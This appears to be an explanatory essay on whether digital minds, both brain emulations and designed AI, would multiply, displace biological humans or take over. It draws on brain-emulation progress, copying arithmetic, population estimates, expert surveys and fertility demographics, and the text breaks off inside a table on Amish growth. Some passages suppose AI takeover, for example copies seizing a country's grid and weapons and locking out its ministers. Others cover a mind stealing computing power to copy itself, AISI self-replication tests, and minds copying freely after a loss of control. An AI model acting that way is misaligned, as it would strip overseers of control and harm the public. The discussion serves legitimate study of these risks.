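# Would digital minds expand and take over in ways biological humans would not?

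## Digital minds, emulations and the question of expansion

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has aims of its own. It could be an emulation, which is a software copy of the working structure of a particular human brain, or a designed AI, which engineers build or train without copying any one brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls an emulation an "em", and older texts call it an "upload". Several authors argue that digital minds of either sort would multiply, gather resources and come to dominate the world. Others reply that human descendants would in time do much the same, so the worry is about growth and power in general, not only digital minds.

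Whether digital minds feel anything matters a great deal for what humans owe them, but much less for how far they would spread. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, thinks that a sufficiently detailed copy of a person would be conscious, but he also considers what would follow if he is wrong. Unconscious copies would still do productive work and believe themselves conscious, as the people they copy do. They could still try to spread through space and set up communities that preserve their values. So for the question of expansion, an "aim" can simply mean whatever steadily steers a system towards some outcomes and away from others.

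### Where the motives come from

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does this by running the same internal causal process, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model could imitate her style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of her would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

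Emulations would also inherit human motives. An emulation of a schoolteacher would start with her attachments, scruples and ambitions, because the structure that produces them would be copied too. Karnofsky expects each copy to think just like the original person at first, then diverge as its experiences differ. Human history is therefore some guide to how emulations would behave, though this is only partly comforting, since human motives have led to a good deal of conquest. A designed AI gets its aims from its training, and those aims may or may not resemble human ones. There is no comparable record from which to predict its behavior.

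Commercial incentives weaken the claim that emulations begin with human motives. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, a fictional emulation of the 2080s. Her makers average the scans of thousands of volunteers, which leaves her incoherent at first. They then adjust her neural parameters by trial and error until she thinks clearly and has the desires they want her to have. Emma has a brain's architecture, but because engineers chose her goals, her behaviour is easier to predict by thinking of her as a designed AI than as a copy of a particular person.

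In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that a connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain's neurons, is enough to reproduce a mind. He grants that anything that plays the role of a belief may be a belief, whether in neurons or in silicon, but he is much less confident that the same holds for experience and motivation. If finer chemical detail matters, it is also far less clear how to build an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling (by dopamine, for instance) that changes how whole circuits respond. Motivation depends heavily on such signals, so it seems quite possible that an early emulation would get memory and reasoning roughly right but motivation somewhat wrong.

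### How far brain emulation has come

Emulating a brain requires recordings of its activity, a map of its wiring, and a model that combines them. The table shows the first two for the animals researchers study most. These data come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the neuron counts come from their report's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Activity recorded at once |
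| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | complete, about ten datasets | about half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete for both sexes | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | about 1 million neurons |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, 104 neurons fully checked | tiny volumes, in clinical settings |

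Wiring maps have improved fastest. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types. Recording neural activity is harder because it requires a living brain, whereas researchers can slice and image a dead one for as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues see severe physical limits on recording neuron by neuron across a whole mammal. They plan to learn in small animals how wiring determines activity, then infer the activity of larger brains from their wiring.

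Computing power is a lesser obstacle. According to the website, a human-scale model would need about 10 exaflops (10 billion billion operations a second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and researchers have already run simplified simulations approaching that size. These simulations test the hardware, but nobody has the data to make them resemble an actual person.

Claims in this field can go well beyond what the work supports, and the best recent example is a claim about a fruit fly. In March 2026, Andregg (2026) announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that his company, Eon Systems, had uploaded one. Eon had combined a public wiring map of the fly brain with a very simple model of the neuron and used the result to control a fly body in a physics simulator, with what Andregg called 91% behaviour accuracy. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome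 models*, Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to join the pieces together, and had not published the specifics.

Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues replied with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the 302-neuron wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body and trained the layers in between by the same kind of learning. The fly walked, which suggests that walking is very weak evidence that a virtual fly has the right brain. The preprint's reviewers backed this challenge to Eon but wanted controls that the team had not run, such as a shuffled or random network. Two of them also pointed out that worm circuits produce rhythms anyway, so the worm's wiring may have contributed to the gait.

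Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, told The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Shiu is a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation* report, whose website discloses his equity in Eon. After the male fly map came out in September, hobbyists soon made demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a working loop from sensation to movement. A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or the electrical properties of the cells at either end.

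Projects on humans are even further from emulation, despite names like "digital twin". According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), a Stanford team will spend five years collecting about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people and train an AI model on it. Functional MRI, one of the team's two methods, cannot resolve single neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as too coarse for emulation. Such a model could be very useful, but it would still be a simulation in their sense.

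According to the at-a-glance summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, brains of under a million neurons could be emulated "within the decade", at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute, which had a scientist on the report, considers human emulation "likely a few decades away". Mandelbaum cites Sandberg's older estimate of a 50% chance by 2064. Bradley and Saad allow that it may not happen for decades, "if ever". These estimates rest on little more than informed judgement, and all of them could prove too late if AI speeds up neuroscience, as Karnofsky, Bradley and Saad think it might.

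Designed AI is far ahead of brain emulation. Companies already sell trained systems that converse and write software, while emulation researchers are still working on the worm and the fly. People dispute whether today's AI systems have aims of their own, and so whether they count as digital minds, but the gap in ability is clear. Emulations are the digital minds most likely to have human motives, but they will probably arrive after designed AI has already changed the world, so those motives offer less reassurance than they would if emulations came first.

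### Expansion, displacement and takeover

Writers on this subject often run together three outcomes that can occur separately.

Expansion is growth in a population's numbers and in the share of energy, matter and space it uses. If a digital engineer made a million copies of herself, and the copies built solar farms in an empty desert to power their computers, the population would expand, perhaps without leaving its neighbours worse off.

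Displacement happens when one group loses most of its resources or influence to another without force, through markets, votes or numbers. If digital engineers underbid every human engineer, and after some years own most of the companies that used to employ the human engineers, they have displaced humans without anyone breaking the law.

Takeover means gaining decisive control over resources and institutions against the will of those who held it. Digital minds could take over without expanding. For example, fifty copies of a digital mind could do so by running a country's power grid and weapons, locking out its ministers and refusing to hand back control.

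Karnofsky expects digital people to become the dominant political and military players, because of their numbers and speed, and probably to decide what life is like for biological humans. The prediction accompanies a scenario that he deliberately tilts towards optimism, in which regulators act early and digital people have full legal rights from the start. He is predicting displacement rather than takeover, because nobody in the scenario seizes power. Better defences against a coup would therefore not prevent this displacement.

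### Three cases and a test

Hanson raised the question in 1994 in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay on the economics of a world in which emulated workers can be copied. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) placed it within the long-run evolution of humanity and its successors. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) examined how closely related copies of emulations could organise. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), by Shulman and Bostrom, discussed the moral and political claims of digital minds in general, not only emulations.

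It is tempting to set digital minds beside humanity as it is today and to put every difference down to the minds. But much of what a digital population would use to grow, such as robots and automated factories, would work just as well for human owners. A fair comparison needs three cases:

- In the biological case, humans reproduce as they do now. A child takes about two decades to become a working adult, and nobody can copy one.
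- In the machine case, biological humans direct fast-growing machines that have no aims of their own. A mining company might own robots that build more robots on its orders. The number of people grows as slowly as before, while the energy and matter under their control need not.
- In the digital case, digital minds act for themselves. They own things, decide whether to make copies, and pursue their own ends.

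Any difference between the machine case and the biological case is due to the machinery. Only a further difference between the machine case and the digital case counts against digital minds as such. Some systems will be borderline. Emma's makers, for example, give her a strong aversion to copying herself. As far as expansion goes, she belongs with the mining robots while that aversion holds, and in the digital case if it fails.

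To assess any mechanism that supposedly drives expansion or takeover, we can ask whether digital minds would reach a different outcome from humans, reach the same outcome sooner, or leave less chance to correct course. If human owners would keep part of a continent wild and digital minds would cover all of it with computers, the outcomes differ. If both would cover all of it, but digital minds would take thirty years and humans three thousand, they differ in speed.

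Speed alone is sometimes unimportant, but it can affect whether people correct mistakes in time. They do so through elections, court cases and the deaths of rulers, all of which happen on a human calendar. A digital mind's subjective speed, the amount of experienced time it lives through per unit of calendar time, could be far higher than a human's. In Bradley and Saad's story, one stage of Emma's testing takes about 10 million subjective years but just under two calendar years. Those figures are invented, but a gap even a thousandth as wide would let a digital society settle its institutions between two human elections. Its values or institutions might then stay fixed for a very long time, a state known as lock-in. If the same changes had happened more slowly, people might have seen where they were heading and turned back, so speed alone could change the outcome.

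The answer also depends on the timescale over which biological humans and digital minds are compared. The claim that human descendants would eventually do the same is weak over a century but much stronger over a million years, so anyone who makes it needs to state the timescale.

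## How fast a digital population can grow

A human society that wants another engineer has to raise and train one, which takes decades. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) puts the cost of raising a child in an American family at between $216,000 and $252,000 over the first 18 years. A digital population could avoid this wait and expense by copying an engineer who is already trained.

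### Copying and the hardware limit

Copying a digital mind would be much like copying any other program. One computer would save the mind's complete state and send it over a network to a second computer, which would load it into memory and run it. The copy would start with the original's skills, memories and unfinished thoughts.

The time it takes to send a copy depends on the size of the file. An emulation that needs a petabyte of memory, the low end of the estimate in the previous section, would take about five and a half hours to cross a 400-gigabit-per-second link. A designed AI could be much smaller. Meta's Llama-3 405B, a large language model, takes up roughly 800 gigabytes in a common format and would cross the same link in about 16 seconds.

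If a digital mind and all its copies each made one new copy a day, one mind would become 17 billion in 34 days. This could not happen in practice, because every copy needs a computer to run on. If two copies share a machine that can run only one at normal speed, each runs at half speed, and the second copy adds no thinking. So Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe exact reproduction as fast and easy provided the hardware is available. Sotala compares hardware to the food and medicine that limit a human population.

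The number of minds that can run at once is therefore

N = H / (c × s)

where H is the computing capacity given to minds, c is the capacity one mind needs to run at human speed, and s is subjective speed as a multiple of human speed. Engineers measure capacity in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. If H is 10^22 FLOP/s and c is 10^15, ten million minds can run at human speed, or one million at ten times human speed.

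Since these quantities multiply and divide, their continuously compounded growth rates add and subtract:

growth rate of N = growth rate of H − growth rate of c − growth rate of s

If the amount of hardware doubles in a year and better software halves the computing power each mind needs, the number of minds can quadruple. If the minds also start running twice as fast, each needs twice as much computing power, so their number can only double. As long as copying a mind is much quicker than building computers, speeding up copying further doesn't make the population grow faster.

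### What the copying advantage is worth

The table shows how a population of 10,000 digital minds would grow over 20 years at two rates of hardware growth, with c and s held constant. It also shows a human group of the same starting size for comparison.

| Case | Growth per year | Population after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital minds, hardware doubles every year | 100% | about 10.5 billion |
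| Digital minds, hardware grows 3% a year | 3% | about 18,000 |
| Humans who double every 20 years | about 3.5% | 20,000 |

Twenty yearly doublings multiply a population by just over a million, which turns 10,000 digital minds into 10.5 billion. But if hardware grows at 3% a year, the digital minds end up slightly behind a human population that doubles in those 20 years, even though an adult digital mind takes only hours to copy. Doubling every 20 years is fast for humans, but possible with large families. The advantage of digital minds depends almost entirely on how fast somebody builds computers for them.

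More efficient software could make up for slow hardware growth for a while. If hardware grew at 3% but the capacity each mind needs halved every two years, the 10,000 minds would become about 18.5 million. The halving can't continue forever, since a mind must presumably do some minimum amount of computing.

Hardware is now growing at roughly the fast rate of one doubling a year, though 20 such doublings in a row would be extraordinary. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, cites estimates by Epoch, which tracks AI trends, that the chipmaker Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips has doubled every ten months. He also reports that computing performance per dollar has improved by about 30% a year.

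Hardware (H) could grow just as fast without digital minds. A company that doubles its computers every year can use them to run weather models, or AI tools that have no aims of their own, which is the machine case from the previous section. With copying, each new computer can hold another agent with its own purposes, and perhaps its own property and vote.

Digital minds might also make hardware grow faster by designing chips and running factories. Sotala describes a "speed explosion" in which digital researchers develop faster computers, move onto them, and develop the next generation sooner. This would continue until it met a bottleneck, such as the time needed to physically build the machines. But AI systems without aims of their own might do the same research for human owners, in which case the acceleration would not be specific to digital minds. Shiller thinks it unclear whether AI researchers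 would need, or even benefit from, robust agency and a lasting individual identity.

### The jump at the start

A digital population can also grow without any new hardware, because H is only the part of the world's computing capacity used for minds. If that part rises from 1% to 100%, the population can grow a hundredfold in the time it takes to reassign the machines. The same growth would take between six and seven years if the population doubled every year. This can happen only once, and afterwards growth falls back to the rate at which new computers are added.

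If the software for digital minds arrives after the necessary hardware, there will already be far more computers than the first minds need to run. Sotala calls this a hardware overhang. Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), reports a related argument. Training an AI system takes far more computing capacity than running it, so a developer that had just trained a digital mind could fairly quickly use the same computers to run thousands to millions of copies.

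The size of the jump would depend on c, the computing power one mind needs, which is extremely uncertain. Shiller estimates that the AI chips made in 2025 have a combined peak speed of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Dividing that by three different estimates of c gives very different populations.

| What one mind needs | FLOP/s | Minds that all AI chips made in 2025 could run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As much as the small language model Llama-2 7B, processing 100 word fragments a second | 1.4 × 10^12 | about 9 billion |
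| As much as a human brain, on an estimate by Joe Carlsmith that Shiller adopts | 10^15 | 13 million |
| As much as a detailed human emulation, on the estimate in the previous section | 10^19 | 1,300 |

Older estimates for emulation vary even more widely. Sotala cites a range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s from the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom. At the top of that range, all the AI chips made in 2025, working together, would run one emulation more than 700 times slower than a living person.

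Nobody has shown that a model as small as Llama-2 7B could be a mind in any interesting sense. Shiller uses it because small models can already do a surprising amount and are probably far from as capable as their size allows. The gap between the rows still makes sense, because an emulation has to reproduce a good deal of biology, whereas engineers designing an AI can use any algorithm that works. So the sudden jump is mostly a possibility for designed AI.

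### Speed against numbers

The formula divides by subjective speed, so a fixed amount of hardware can run fewer minds if each runs faster. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computer clocks run millions of times faster than human neurons fire. They think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. They also cite Hanson's argument that doubling a mind's speed would take about twice the hardware, up to speeds well above the human level.

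If the computing power a mind needs rises in proportion to its speed, hardware that can run 1,000 minds at human speed can instead run ten minds at 100 times human speed. Either group does 1,000 subjective years of thinking in total each calendar year.

The cost eventually rises because some steps of a computation have to wait for others to finish. Sotala explains this with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, spreading the work over n processors makes it faster by a factor of

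1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 99% of the work can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it only 91 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster. A mind near its speed limit could still use extra processors to hold more in working memory or follow more trains of thought at once, as Sotala suggests. Its owner might prefer to use them to run copies of the mind.

Speed matters whenever one thought has to follow another, even though it does not increase the total amount of thinking. A committee running 1,000 times faster than a human one could finish a week's discussion in about ten minutes, while a thousand committees at human speed would still need a week. Sotala calculates that even a mind running only 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking time each year.

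Speed also shortens generations. Copying can spread a skill only after some mind has learned it. If a new kind of mind needed 20 subjective years of education, it would finish in about ten weeks at 100 times human speed, and copying could begin the same day. Sotala adds related shortcuts. Minds might share a single skill as a separate module, without copying the whole mind. They could test changes to themselves on thousands of copies and keep the changes that worked. When an emulation grew tired, a snapshot taken while it was fresh could replace it.

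Faster thinking may improve the design of a chip factory, but it doesn't make concrete set faster. If hardware doubles once a calendar year, minds running at 1,000 times human speed live through a thousand subjective years between doublings, so their population grows by about 0.07% per subjective year. They would have plenty of time to debate whether each doubling was wise, and might therefore govern their own growth quite well. Humans would have only one year between doublings and would find it very hard to take part in the debate.

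Some digital minds may prefer running faster to making copies of themselves. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind can buy more subjective years of life by running faster, an option humans rarely have. A wealthy digital mind might spend its entire fortune on speed and never make a copy. The number of minds would then understate how much energy and matter the population had taken up.

### How many minds people would want

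Hardware limits how many digital minds can exist, but the population will reach that limit only if someone wants that many. Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published two estimates in January 2026, one based on demand and the other on computing capacity.

He counts an AI system as a digital mind if it displays enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. To meet the first criterion, a system only has to appear to have consistent goals, and he leaves open whether such systems are conscious. His category is therefore broader than minds with aims of their own and probably includes some systems that would never try to expand.

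To estimate demand, Shiller considered possible uses one at a time, including virtual friends, employees, robot labourers, military drones and game characters. For each, he estimated when a workable product would appear, how many customers it might have and how quickly they would adopt it. He then added up the results.

For the computing estimate, he projected the world's stock of AI chips, guessed what share would go to digital minds, and divided that share by the computing capacity one mind needs. This is the formula above with s set to 1. The table gives his results, except for the moderate 2050 figure, which comes from applying his method to his inputs.

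| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high | Computing, moderate | Computing, optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

The high demand figures are less likely than they look. Shiller added together the 97.5th percentile for every product, so demand would reach those totals only if virtual friends, robot labourers, simulated people and all the other products were extremely successful at the same time.

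In the moderate computing scenario, digital minds get 0.01% of the world's AI computing capacity, and yearly spending on chips reaches about $1 trillion. In the optimistic scenario, they get 0.1%, and spending reaches about $2.5 trillion. Both columns use the small language model as the measure of one mind. The moderate figure for 2050 falls from 2.3 billion to about 3 million if the human brain is the measure instead, so I would not put much weight on any single number.

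Shiller's main finding is that demand will probably limit the number of digital minds in the coming decades more than computing capacity will. Even 0.01% of capacity would more than meet the median demand in every year of the table, and if demand did outrun supply, customers would pay for more chips. Many minds would also share hardware. He expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so hardware that could run one mind continuously could serve up to 28 friends at different times. He is less worried about electricity than one might expect. He calculates that 1% of the world's supply would cost under $100 billion a year and could power around 10^23 FLOP/s of present-day chips, and chips are becoming more efficient.

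People only want so many friends and tutors, which limits the demand for digital minds in these social roles. Such roles dominate Shiller's median estimate. Demand from research and simulated worlds has no such natural limit. These uses are less likely to involve digital minds in large numbers, but if they do, the numbers could be enormous, which raises his mean estimate for 2050 to 12 billion.

The computing scenarios also show growth slowing. In the optimistic one, the population rises from 249 billion in 2045 to 284 billion in 2050, or about 2.7% a year, compared with 3% in the worked example. The slowdown follows from Shiller's assumption that progress in chips and spending on them will level off. He describes his scenarios as lower bounds because they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up hardware development. For both reasons, the scenarios are weak evidence that growth would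 slow.

Human demand limits the number of digital minds only while humans are the only customers. A digital mind with its own income could pay for its own copies, even if humans wanted few virtual friends. Shiller considers "free agents", AI systems that pursue their own interests without an assigned role, and expects people to build relatively few of them. But he says that without regulation some might reproduce and reach very large numbers, and that his model does not capture this.

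### What the surveyed experts expect

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those whose capacity to be better or worse off was roughly human or greater. The median participant gave a 50% chance that such a mind would exist by 2050.

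For the growth questions, participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated how long digital minds would collectively take to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion.

Taken as a single path, these medians imply that the population would grow 1,000-fold in the second year, then about tenfold a year until the fifth, then about fourfold a year until the tenth. This is roughly what we would expect if the first minds spread onto existing computers and then had to wait for new ones. The path is only approximate because the medians come from four separate questions and may not match any one participant's view.

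A population of a trillion digital minds looks difficult to reach on hardware alone. According to one argument in the responses, a trillion minds that each need as much computing as a human brain would require 10^27 FLOP/s. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the whole world has about 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s in 2050, roughly 30 times too little even if every AI chip ran digital minds. His most optimistic scenario has about three times the necessary amount, so the minds would need a third of all capacity. Better software could close the gap, which is what participants thinking in terms of "effective" computing had in mind. A billion minds would need 10^24 FLOP/s, about 3% of the moderate scenario's capacity in 2045.

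Participants disagreed a great deal. Among those who did not answer "never", the median time to match a billion humans was five years, but the mean was 89 because a few people expected growth to take centuries. Participants said growth could be slowed by weak demand, shortages of capital and energy, slow progress in robotics, and governments that ban digital minds or limit how many a company may make.

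The median forecasts may also be too fast. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. The forecasts are also conditional on a first digital mind by 2040, and one respondent pointed out that digital minds are presumably fairly easy to make in a world where that happens. The forecasts are of welfare capacity, not headcount, so a few minds with enormous welfare capacity could match a million humans, although most participants doubted that such minds would contribute much in the first ten years.

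### Who would do the multiplying

Digital minds may not want to multiply. Humans have children partly because they evolved to want sex and children, but neither desire is a desire for exact duplicates. An emulated accountant might dislike having a copy with an equal claim to her savings and her husband. But a copy could share her workload, or survive if her computer failed. Emulations would probably differ about copying as much as people differ about having children.

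A designed AI with an open-ended aim would have a more practical reason to copy itself. If it wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, and its copies would share that aim, each copy would help prove more of them, even if the AI did not value copies for their own sake. An AI that only wanted to keep one household's accounts in order would have little use for a second copy.

Even if very few minds wanted to multiply, those few could soon become the majority. Suppose one mind in a thousand copies itself once a year, each of its copies does the same, and the rest never copy themselves. Given enough hardware, the copiers would match the others in number after ten years and outnumber them a thousand to one after twenty. But a mind cannot copy itself if it has no computers and no way to earn or steal any.

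A digital mind that stole computing power might not be able to make many copies of itself at first. In a rough 2012 estimate, Sotala concluded that a mind as good at taking over computers as the best malware authors of the day could make about 12,000 copies. He assumed that personal computers would become a hundred times more powerful and that the mind would need 10^13 FLOP/s.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The tests are simplified, and AISI considers success in real-world conditions unlikely. It also says there is "not yet evidence" of models attempting self-replication spontaneously, as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

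Owners have a simpler motive for copying, which is profit. Sotala, following Hanson, notes that another copy is worth making as long as it earns more than it costs to run, whether or not the mind wants to be copied. Today's AI systems already spread this way. Caviola and Saad give the example of ChatGPT, which had more than 400 million weekly users in February 2025, all of whom get access to a new model as soon as OpenAI releases it.

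Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure would also lead owners to erase obsolete minds very often and give their hardware to newer ones. A particular mind could go from a million copies to none in an afternoon without changing the total population. It would be misleading to say that such a mind was expanding, since its number of copies would depend entirely on its owner's finances.

While owners make these decisions, the growth of a digital population is close to the machine case. Governments can tax the owners, license them or forbid them to make more copies, and human demand limits how many copies are worth making. These limits weaken once digital minds hold property and decide for themselves, which could happen when the population is already large. If owners had made a billion minds to meet demand, and a new law or a loss of control then left those minds free to copy themselves,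 the free population would start at a billion.

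## How far biological humans would expand without digital minds

The number of biological humans may soon stop growing. The United Nations' latest forecast, *World Population Prospects 2024*, gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the central projection is a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so the population would grow by about a quarter before peaking.

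### Why the population is levelling off

Women had an average of four children in the mid-1970s and now have about 2.2, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are below that. The world population is still rising because the large generations of recent decades are now having children and because people live longer.

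Researchers agree less about why women have fewer children. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, list lower child mortality, higher incomes, more women in paid work and better contraception as the usual explanations, but add that researchers still debate how much each one matters. Hanson, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, sees falling fertility as one symptom of a society's norms drifting away from those that help it survive.

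The world's population could peak much sooner than the UN expects. In a study reported in APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026. They found a downward trend in 219 of 236 countries and no sign of levelling off in any of them. If the trend continues, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion by 2056.

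If fertility stayed at 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 71% the size of the one before, and 10 billion people would become roughly 350 million after ten generations, or about three centuries. On this path, biological humans would not fill the Earth, let alone anything beyond it.

### Whether selection would restore growth

Some researchers expect the decline to reverse, because people who want many children leave more descendants than people who don't. Suppose that 99% of a population have 1.6 children per woman, 1% have five, and all children grow up to have families the same size as their parents did. The population shrinks to 57% of its original size by the third generation. By the fourth, the large families make up about half of it, and by the fifth it is back to its original size and growing fast.

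Real children copy their parents much less closely. Collins and Page measure the genetic part of this resemblance by heritability, the share of variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 extra children for each extra child her mother had, and inferred a heritability of 0.4. Later estimates for modern populations mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3.

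They then replace one part of the UN's method. The UN has fertility in low-fertility countries settle around a long-run average. Collins and Page instead use a standard equation from animal and plant breeding:

rise in fertility per generation = heritability × (children in the average child's family − children per woman)

The two quantities in the brackets differ because an average over children counts a family with six children six times and a childless woman not at all. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes the difference always exactly one child. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, which they take to be 30 years. The table shows the results by the end of the century.

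| Median projection for 2100 | UN method | With heritable fertility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| Children per woman, North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

The baseline of 11.3 billion is out of date. It is 1.1 billion above the UN's current figure for 2100, a gap as large as the effect of heritable fertility in the model.

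The model becomes hard to believe over longer periods. A steady rise of 0.3 children per generation would take Europe to about 5.5 children per woman by 2400. The rise would probably slow before then, because selection uses up the genetic variation it acts on. Collins and Page explain the same way why fertility had almost no heritability before its modern decline.

They also assume that no new way of life will push fertility down again, though they admit that one might. Their examples include new medical technologies and virtual reality attractive enough to change how people spend time together. But they think each new influence would have to differ in kind from the old ones, because the growing part of the population would consist of people who had large families despite contraception and careers.

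The historical evidence for a rebound is weak. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson finds it suspicious that selection for higher fertility should be about to reverse the decline now, when it did not visibly rescue the Greek and Roman empires or halt the decline of the last few centuries. The ancient cases may be weak evidence against a rebound if fertility was barely heritable then. A coauthor of the 2019 journal version of Collins and Page's paper replied to Hanson that anyone who predicts a permanent decline must explain how culture keeps overcoming an effect that accumulates with every generation.

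### Children who leave

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show how culture could do this even if large families run in families. They count only women, so that one daughter each is exactly replacement. In their simplest model, people with low fertility always have low-fertility children, and the high-fertility group shrinks if

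p × F < 1

where F is the number of daughters per high-fertility woman and p is the share of those daughters who grow up to want large families too. If F is 1.2 and p is 80%, the product is 0.96. The group has more than enough children to replace itself, but too many of them leave.

Converts do not necessarily stop the population from shrinking. Arenberg and colleagues add a low-fertility group with 0.33 daughters per woman, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. The population still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation in the long run, even though high-fertility women make up roughly three quarters of it. A researcher who surveyed these families would find a strong correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility, and might wrongly conclude that the population would grow.

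Religious Zionists in Israel come close to the threshold. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel under threat by lack of basic education for ultra-Orthodox*, they have 4.0 children per woman, but 45% leave the community. If two of the four children are daughters and 55% of them stay, each woman has 1.1 daughters who remain. Without converts, the group barely grows, even though its birth rate is about twice the replacement level.

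F can also fall. Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility fell in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries. They also found declines in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, defined by region, religion, schooling, and whether the women lived in a city. Among both religious and non-religious American women, completed family size dropped by about 20% between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

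Neither model settles what will happen. Work by the economist Tom Vogl partly supports Collins and Page. He finds that as a country's fertility nears replacement, the links between parents' and children's fertility strengthen and begin to raise the average. But Arenberg and colleagues cite his later finding that these links are weak in low-fertility populations. Selection can restore growth only if some group maintains both high fertility and high retention for centuries.

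Digital minds would have an advantage here because an exact copy starts out with the original's attitude to copying. This means p is close to 1 at first, although the copy may change its mind later.

### The Amish and the Haredim

Hanson thinks such groups already exist. He predicts that unless something big changes, insular, fertile cultures such as the Amish and the Haredim will eclipse today's dominant culture within a few centuries. The Amish are a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy, and the Haredim are ultra-Orthodox Jews. Hanson says both populations have long doubled every two decades. Most statistics on Haredi growth come from Israel.

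The population counts broadly support him. The Amish figure for 1900 below comes from Holmes, in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, and the other Amish figures come from Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) and Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000*. The Haredi figures come from Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*. The doubling times follow from the counts.

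| Group | Period | Population at start and end | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amish | 1900–2026 | about 5,000 to 421,200 | 20 years |
| Amish | 2000–2025 | 177,910 to 410,955 | 21 years |
| Amish | 2017–2026 | 318,390 to 421,200 | 22 years |
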